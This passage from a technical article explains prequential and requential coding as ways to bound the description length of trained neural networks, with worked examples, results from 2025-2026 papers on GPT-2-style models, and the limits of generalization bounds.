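On the graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. Blier and Ollivier already suggested interpreting it as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. A receiver that has the weights needs only the second term instead of the whole prequential code.

In an invented example, a training run has six batches of a million tokens each, and the finished model needs 4 bits per token to encode each batch.

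| Batch | Million bits before training on it | Million bits with the finished model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 33.8 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The prequential code is 33.8 million bits long, and the estimate for the model is 9.8 million bits. Another hundred batches at 4.0 bits per token would add 400 million bits to the code but would not change the estimate. If the tokens were random, the loss would never fall and the estimate would be zero. The estimate is also small for very simple data, because the loss falls to its final level almost immediately.

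The usual justification is the symmetry of information. With d for the data and w for the final weights, it gives

K(w) = K(d,w) − K(d|w)

up to small terms. The prequential code rebuilds both d and w, so its length can stand in for K(d,w), if one ignores the seed and training code. The finished model's loss on the data can stand in for K(d|w). Subtracting one from the other gives the estimate.

### Why the estimate is not a code

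The figure of 9.8 million bits comes from a subtraction, and the sender has no message of that length from which the receiver could rebuild the weights. Every bit of the 33.8-million-bit message helps to specify the data, so no part of it describes the model alone. Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why the symmetry of information doesn't close this gap.

One problem is that both lengths are upper bounds, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the quantity being estimated. The estimate goes up if the prequential code is longer than K(d,w), and down if the finished model's code is longer than K(d|w).

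The string of ones and zeros shows how the estimate can be too low. Encoding the string takes 7,226 bits with the prequential code and 7,219 with the finished model, so the estimate is about 7 bits. But the finished model consists of the two counts, and specifying them takes 13.3 bits because there are 10,001 possible counts of ones. The estimate is too low because 7,219 is too much to subtract. A receiver who knows that there are exactly 2,000 ones needs only 7,213 bits for the string, and subtracting that from the prequential length gives the correct 13.3.

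The estimate is too high for the overconfident network trained on random labels. The prequential code takes about 300,000 bits, and the second term is almost zero because the finished network fits every label, so the estimate is about 300,000 bits. But a receiver with the images, seed and code could rebuild the same weights from a plain list of the labels, which takes only 166,096 bits.

The other reason is running time. Suppose 33.8 and 24 million bits were the true values of K(d,w) and K(d|w). A program of about 9.8 million bits for w would then exist, but the standard proof finds it in an impractical way:

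1. Run every program of up to 33.8 million bits and collect all the pairs of a dataset and a weight file that they print.
2. List the weight files that occur with about 2^24,000,000 or more different datasets.
3. Describe w by its position in this list.

There are fewer than 2^33,800,001 pairs, so the list has at most about 2^9,800,000 entries, and specifying a position in it takes about 9.8 million bits. But a receiver would have to run about 2^33,800,000 programs to rebuild the list. The definition of epiplexity requires a time limit, so the estimate can't be used to certify a model's length under that definition.

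Yang and colleagues measured the same difference, the prequential regret, on CIFAR-10 and interpreted it more carefully. They fix the images and let the labels and the random choices of training vary, which produces a distribution over trained weights. If the network fits its labels almost perfectly and some further assumptions hold, the average regret is an upper bound on the average length of the weights in a code built for that distribution. But to build the code, the receiver would need to know the probability of every possible labeling and which weights each one leads to. The theorem also bounds only the average length, not the length for a particular network.

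The regret subtracts the finished model's loss on its training set. Yang and colleagues mention a related quantity, the excess description length, which subtracts the loss on a test set instead. The two differ little when a model sees each example once, but they can differ greatly after many passes over the data. For example, a network that memorizes random labels has almost no loss on its training set, so the regret is nearly the whole prequential code. Its loss on test labels is as high as before training, so the excess description length is close to zero.

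### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The estimate is popular because it needs only the loss curve of an ordinary run and doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. In 2025, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* used it to measure how much information language models contain as they grow. According to Qiu and colleagues, that paper's strongest valid bounds on test loss came from rounding the weights to 4 bits. The paper used the estimate to argue that the gap between training and test loss should vanish for very large models, so that prediction was less secure than the bounds.

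Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used the estimate to predict which features a network will rely on. Their images show colored handwritten digits, and the network has to tell small digits from large ones. It can use the digit's shape, its color or a watermark at the edge of the image. Color is easy to learn but unreliable. The watermarks can be highly predictive, but the network has to memorize many arbitrary patterns to use them.

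For each way of predicting the labels, they add the estimated length of the predictor to the extra bits it costs on N examples:

total = L(p) + N · KL(p*‖p),

where p is the predictor, p* the true distribution of the labels and KL the average divergence per example. With invented numbers, suppose the color rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while the shape rule takes 10,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The color rule has the lower total up to 45,000 examples, and the shape rule has the lower total beyond that.

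Marty and colleagues found that, with more data, the networks switched features in the order this theory predicts, from color to shape in one setting and from shape to watermarks in another. This supports using the estimate to compare predictors, though the exact crossover is sensitive to errors. In the invented example, an error of 1,000 bits in either length moves the crossover by 5,000 examples.

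Finzi and colleagues used the prequential estimate to measure epiplexity and checked it against requential coding, which, unlike the estimate, produces a valid code for a model. On four groups of datasets, the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one, but the two ranked the datasets similarly, especially within each group. Requential coding took 2 to 10 times as long to compute, so they recommend the prequential estimate for rough comparisons, particularly when the loss curve already exists for a run that took a lot of compute. They warn that the rankings may not agree for other datasets or training settings.

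## Paying only for what the model learns

A prequential code specifies every token of the training data, including details that no model could have predicted. Someone who only wants a good model doesn't need those details, since other text from the same source would have trained a model about as good. Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues published in July 2026, saves bits by never sending the real data. The receiver trains a student network on text that the student generates. The sender uses a teacher network to choose which of these texts the student trains on, and the message records only those choices.

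### Sending a random sample

The picks rely on relative entropy coding, a way to send someone a random sample from a distribution Q when they know only another distribution P. The sender and receiver use the same seed to generate the same numbered list of samples from P. The sender picks one using a rule that makes the chosen sample follow Q, and sends its number. Flamich and Gündüz (2026), in *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes*, compare this to a secret message hidden in a printed book. If both people own the same edition, the sender only has to say which letters to read.

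Suppose P is a fair coin, while Q gives 0 a probability of 0.8 and 1 a probability of 0.2. Under the simplest rule, rejection sampling, the sender goes down the list, accepting every 0 and accepting each 1 with a probability of one quarter. Half the samples on the list are 0s and an eighth are accepted 1s, so 80% of the accepted samples are 0s, as Q requires. If the list starts 1, 1, 0 and both 1s are rejected, the sender transmits the number 3.

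This is pointless for one symbol, which takes only one bit to send directly, but it can save many bits on a long string. A code built for the fair coin needs 10,000 bits for 10,000 symbols drawn from Q. Of these, 7,219 bits are the entropy of Q and 2,781 are the divergence KL(Q‖P). A good relative entropy code needs little more than the 2,781 bits. It can leave out the entropy because the sender doesn't care which string the receiver gets, as long as it is a random draw from Q.

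Rejection sampling takes many more bits than KL(Q‖P). For a string of 50 symbols, KL(Q‖P) is 13.9 bits, but the sender would go through 16 billion candidate strings on average, and the index of the accepted string would take about 34 bits.

A better rule is the Poisson functional representation. It gives each candidate a time Tₙ, a running total of random waiting times, and selects the candidate with the smallest Tₙ × P/Q. For the coin, P/Q is 0.625 for a 0 and 2.5 for a 1. If the first three candidates are 1, 0 and 0, with times 0.4, 1.1 and 1.5, their scores are 1.0, 0.69 and 0.94, so the sender transmits the number 2. The sender can stop looking there because all later candidates have times above 1.5, which puts their scores above 0.94. Because the times increase, the rule favors candidates near the top of the list, whose numbers are short.

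*Algorithms for the Communication of Samples* (Theis and Yosri, 2021) introduces a variant called ordered random coding. It searches about 2^KL candidates and selects a sample that approximately follows Q. For the 50 symbols, this means about 15,000 candidates instead of 16 billion.

### The two training loops

A requential code repeats this for every batch of a training run. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained student P₀, and step t goes as follows:

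1. From the seed and the step number, both sides get the same numbered list of batches generated by the current student Pₜ.
2. The sender selects a batch that follows the distribution of the teacher, Qₜ, and transmits its number in a message mₜ.
3. The receiver generates the batch with that number.
4. Both sides train the student on the batch, which gives both of them Pₜ₊₁.

The receiver can generate the selected batch without generating the earlier candidates on the list. The sender also trains the teacher, usually on real data, but the receiver needs neither the teacher nor the data.

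If w now stands for the student's final weights, the bound becomes

K(w) ≤ K(s) + K(c) + Σ |mₜ| + O(1).

The description still includes the seed and training code, but the messages replace the data. This resembles the encoding for MeZO, where the training examples affect the weights only through one recorded number per step. AlphaZero also trains on its own output, but a short search program computes what the network should imitate, so the receiver needs no messages. For text, the guidance comes from real data, so the sender has to transmit it.

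As with a prequential code, the receiver has to replay the run exactly.

### The length of the messages

The number of the selected batch can be any positive whole number j. Qiu and colleagues write it in the Elias delta code, which takes at most log₂ j + 2 log₂(1 + log₂ j) + 1 bits. With the Poisson rule, log₂ j is on average at most KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) + 1.54. Substituting this for log₂ j gives an expected total of at most

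Σ [KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)) + κ],

where κ is a constant below 5.21. Other versions of relative entropy coding have only one logarithm instead of two, but the receiver would need to know the divergence in advance, which it can't compute without the teacher. Theis and Yosri cite a proof that some distributions require at least one logarithm.

The extra terms hardly matter for large batches. If the average divergence is 0.05 bits per token and the batch has 524,288 tokens, the divergence for the batch is about 26,200 bits, and the other two terms add only 35 bits.

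The bound applies to the expected length, so a particular run could produce longer messages. For a model with 100 million weights, Qiu and colleagues estimate a probability of at least 99% that the total length of the messages by the end of training would exceed the expected total by less than 1%.

### Choosing the teacher

The teacher must be better than the student for the student to learn anything, but a large gap between them takes many bits to encode. Suppose the student gives 0 a probability of 0.5. A teacher that gives it 0.8 takes 0.278 bits per symbol. A teacher that gives it 0.65 is half as far from the student's probability but takes only 0.066 bits, about a quarter as many. Even if the student then needs twice as many symbols to make the same progress, the total number of bits is about half.

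Qiu and colleagues give the teacher and student the same architecture, initial weights and hyperparameters, so the divergence between them starts at zero. The two models then differ only because the teacher trains on real batches and the student trains on generated ones.

Two techniques shorten the code further. One is teacher smoothing, in which the sender generates the student's training data from a running average of the teacher's recent weights. Small batches of real data make the teacher's weights fluctuate, and the student would otherwise need extra bits to follow these fluctuations.

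The other technique, iso-loss projection, happens at steps 100, 150, 225 and so on. The sender replaces the teacher with a copy of the student and trains this copy on real data until it reaches the old teacher's loss. The new teacher usually differs less from the student than the old one did. The student doesn't train in the meantime, so this adds no bits, but it uses more real data and computing time.

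Finzi and colleagues relate the length of the requential code to the prequential estimate, which is the area between a loss curve and its final level. The requential code's length is roughly the area between the student's loss curve and the teacher's. The prequential estimate is roughly how long that code would be if the finished network were the teacher from the first step. That teacher's loss would be much lower than the student's for most of the run, which helps explain why the prequential estimate is usually several times larger.

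### Results for 100 million weights

Qiu and colleagues compared the codes on the models mentioned earlier, which were eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers with 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens. They used three datasets. OpenWebText is web text, which they split into single characters. CIFAR-5M is a set of small images, which they converted to grayscale and fed to the model one pixel at a time. FineWeb is also web text, split into words and pieces of words.

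The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. On all three datasets it was shorter than the 400 million bits needed to store the weights at 4 bits each, and much shorter for OpenWebText and the images. Smoothing and iso-loss projection shortened the code without making the student's predictions worse.

Four bits per weight is a demanding comparison because Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding trained weights to 4 bits, a form of quantization, does no harm, although it normally makes a model slightly worse. They also found that the requential code was much shorter than the prequential estimate.

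### Larger models and ensembles

Qiu and colleagues also varied the size of the model. On OpenWebText and the images, the models had between 1.7 million and 247 million weights, and each trained on 5 billion real tokens. On FineWeb, the largest had a billion weights and trained on 20 billion tokens. The researchers then measured how many bits each model needed to reach the final loss of the smallest one. The larger models needed fewer bits, even though they had up to about a hundred times as many weights. For the largest models, the code used well under one bit per weight.

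The code records training steps instead of weights, and a larger model needs fewer steps to reach a given loss because it learns more from each token. When the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of weights, the total code for a fully trained model still gets longer with model size, but more slowly than the list of weights does.

Each member of the ensembles mentioned earlier had 77 million weights. All members trained on the same generated text from different initial weights. The sender compared the teacher with the average of their predictions, so one series of messages could rebuild the whole ensemble. An average of several networks follows the teacher more closely than a single network, which keeps the divergence small.

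Part of the saving comes from computing power, because a receiver with a larger student or more ensemble members does more work for each bit it receives. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a large model could also help to encode a small model's training data, which might shorten the small model's description too. The experiments therefore show that large models have short descriptions, but not that small models need longer ones.

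### Bounds on the loss for new text

A valid code leads to a guarantee about new data, as with the Occam bound. The version for language models is

R ≤ R̂ + C ln V + (σ + √2)√C, with C = (L ln 2 + ln(1,000/δ)) / D.

Here R̂ is the training loss in nats per token, R the expected loss, L the length of the code in bits and D the number of real training tokens. V is the vocabulary size, and σ depends on how much the loss varies between tokens. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

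The requential code takes about 1 bit per weight for language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, which makes C about 0.035. Without the σ term, the bound adds 0.64 nats to the training loss for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At 4 bits per weight, C is four times as large and the bound adds 2.03 nats.

In the experiments, the requential bound was lower than the bound from ideal 4-bit rounding, the method behind the best earlier results for such models. With 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText for every model, the requential bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the number of weights grew from 1.7 million to 247 million. When the data instead grew with the model, at 20 tokens per weight, the difference between the bound and the training loss fell to 0.26 nats for the largest model.

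The guarantee applies to the student once its predictions are mixed with a small share of uniform guessing. In the theorem, R is the average loss on a fresh next token after each passage of the training text. The guarantee doesn't cover new documents, so a model could satisfy the bound and still do worse on documents about other subjects.

Qiu and colleagues found that the number of bits per weight falls as a power law in model size. If this continued forever, the difference between the bound and the training loss would shrink to zero. This prediction was previously based on the prequential estimate but is now based on a valid code. However, the power law comes from the five largest models tested on each dataset, none of which has much more than a billion weights.

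The largest models in the experiments trained on about 20 tokens per weight, while recent open models often train on hundreds. The requential code grows with every training step, but a list of rounded weights stays the same size. In the experiments, 4-bit rounding was already competitive for small models trained on a lot of data per weight, so the requential code may have a smaller advantage for many models in use.

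### Training on the same text again

In another experiment, a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but after about one pass over the data the penalty for code length rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound was lowest around that point. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as a prediction that the model gradually overfits because it memorizes the repeated text.

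The explanation is plausible, but the bound can't show when the loss on new text starts to rise. Every step lengthens the code, whatever the student learns from it, while repeated text adds no new examples to the bound. One could compare this run with another that has the same number of steps but uses fresh text throughout. If the code grew faster with repeated text, that would be better evidence of memorization.

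### Random strings, images and text

The length of the code can also measure how much a model learns from a dataset. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens from each of several sources. The code was very short for random strings and for strings that repeated a simple pattern. It was much longer for images, and longest for text.

The prequential code, which includes the full entropy of the data, can't show these differences. Quantization can't either, because the size of a rounded weight file depends mainly on the number of weights.

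For random strings, the result depends on training for only one pass. A teacher that sees each string once learns nothing from it that helps with the next one, so it stays close to the student. After many passes, it would begin to memorize the strings, and transferring what it had memorized to the student would take bits. Qiu and colleagues chose a single pass for this reason.

### The student is a different network

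A requential code describes the student, whose weights differ from those of the teacher or of any network trained on the real data in the usual way. To compress an existing model, the sender would have to train a student to imitate it, and the student would only approximate the original. Quantization is also approximate, but it can start from a finished weight file, while a requential code requires a new training run with a teacher.

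A requential code for Open-1B would therefore show that a network with similar predictions has a short description, but it would give no new bound on the K of the published weights.

The student may also have memorized less than the original. Suppose a telephone number appears once in 2 billion tokens of training text, and the original network can recite it when given the right name. If the original generates the student's 2 billion training tokens and reproduces the number about as often as the training text does, the student will see the number only about once and may well not remember it. The original may therefore contain many such numbers even if the student has a short code.

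### The time needed to encode

Nobody could send these models with one message per batch, because the sender would have to search about 2^KL candidates for each batch. For a divergence of 26,200 bits, that number has nearly 8,000 digits. Theis and Yosri cite a proof that no general method of this kind can run in time polynomial in the number of bits sent. Flamich and Gündüz describe fast methods for some special cases, such as adding noise to a single number.

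The sender can save time by splitting each batch into blocks and sending a message for each block. The table applies formulas from Qiu and colleagues to a model with 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens, and assumes a divergence of 0.05 bits per token throughout.

| Tokens per block | Candidates per block | Total code, million bits | Encoding time, in ordinary training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
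| 100 | 32 | 308 | 23 |
| 200 | about 1,000 | 221 | about 680 |
| 400 | about 1 million | 170 | about 700,000 |
| 524,288 | about 2^26,200 | 100 | impossible |

With blocks of 100 tokens, the code is three times as long as with whole batches, but still shorter than the 400 million bits needed to store the weights at 4 bits each. Encoding would take as much computation as 23 training runs, which is a lot but possible for a model of this size. In a real run the divergence varies, and the steps where it is high would take far longer to encode. The sender would also need somewhat more candidates to make the samples follow the teacher closely.

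Decoding takes about as long as ordinary training, whatever the block size.

Qiu and colleagues report calculated bounds on message length, since they did not run the encoder. They drew each batch directly from the teacher, trained the student on it and added up the divergences. The student's batches follow the same distribution as they would with real messages. The procedure takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 1.33 times if the teacher's checkpoints already exist.

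This is enough for the generalization bound and the bound on K, which require only that a short code exists. Storing a model in less disk space still requires doing the search.

### Memorized content in the code

In the earlier example, where one of 2²⁰ rules produced 10,000 labels and 5% of the labels were flipped at random, the code includes information about the rule but not about which labels were flipped. Suppose the student first treats all the rules as equally likely and updates these probabilities correctly after every label. The teacher has the correct rule but no record of which labels were flipped, so it generates labels with random flips of its own. The total divergence is then at most 20 bits on average, since the student only has to learn which rule is correct. A prequential code for the real labels takes 2,884 bits, of which 2,864 describe the flips.

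If the teacher has also memorized every flip, and the student can memorize them too, then learning which labels were flipped takes the same 2,864 bits as before, even after the student knows the rule. Adding the 20 bits for the rule makes the student's code as long as the prequential one.

Requential coding therefore leaves out noise that the teacher hasn't learned. It doesn't separate memorized content from learned structure, because both add to the divergence in the same way. A code of 2,884 bits could describe a student that learned a simple rule and memorized the flips, or one that learned a much more complicated rule and memorized nothing.

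Training for one pass makes memorization less likely but doesn't rule it out. Many passages appear on thousands of web pages, so a model may see them often enough in one pass to memorize them. Finding out how much of the code is memorized content would still require a description of the source or a reference model, as in the measurements by Morris and colleagues.

The code can also include information that the final student has forgotten. If a student learns a list of telephone numbers and then trains on chess games until it has forgotten them, the messages that conveyed the numbers stay in the code, because later training can only add to it. Qiu and colleagues consider removing forgotten information an important open problem. The length of the code is therefore an upper bound on what the student has retained, and a different teacher might produce a similar student with a shorter code.

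### Later work in 2026

The bound that Yang and colleagues proved for the prequential regret in October 2026 can fail when a network fits its training data poorly or memorizes it strongly. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, 3 of the 99 networks had a negative regret, and all three had a training accuracy below 25%. A requential code can't have a negative length, because the divergence at each step is at least zero.

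Researchers who want to measure how much a model can learn from a dataset still use the prequential estimate. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses it to approximate the size of the final model. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) mentions both methods but needs a quantity that takes little compute for each batch and that gradient descent can optimize directly, which neither method naturally provides.

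*PRECOCIAL* (2026) applies the prequential estimate to 26 programs that generate synthetic training data. A small network with 690,000 weights made one pass over 40,000 sequences from each program. Programs written by language models scored higher on average than simple ones written by hand. In all three searches for programs that help a model learn Wikipedia text, the final program scored higher than the first.

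The estimate was less useful for comparing similar programs. In two of the three searches, a program from the fifth round scored higher than the final one, although training on the final program's data led to better predictions.
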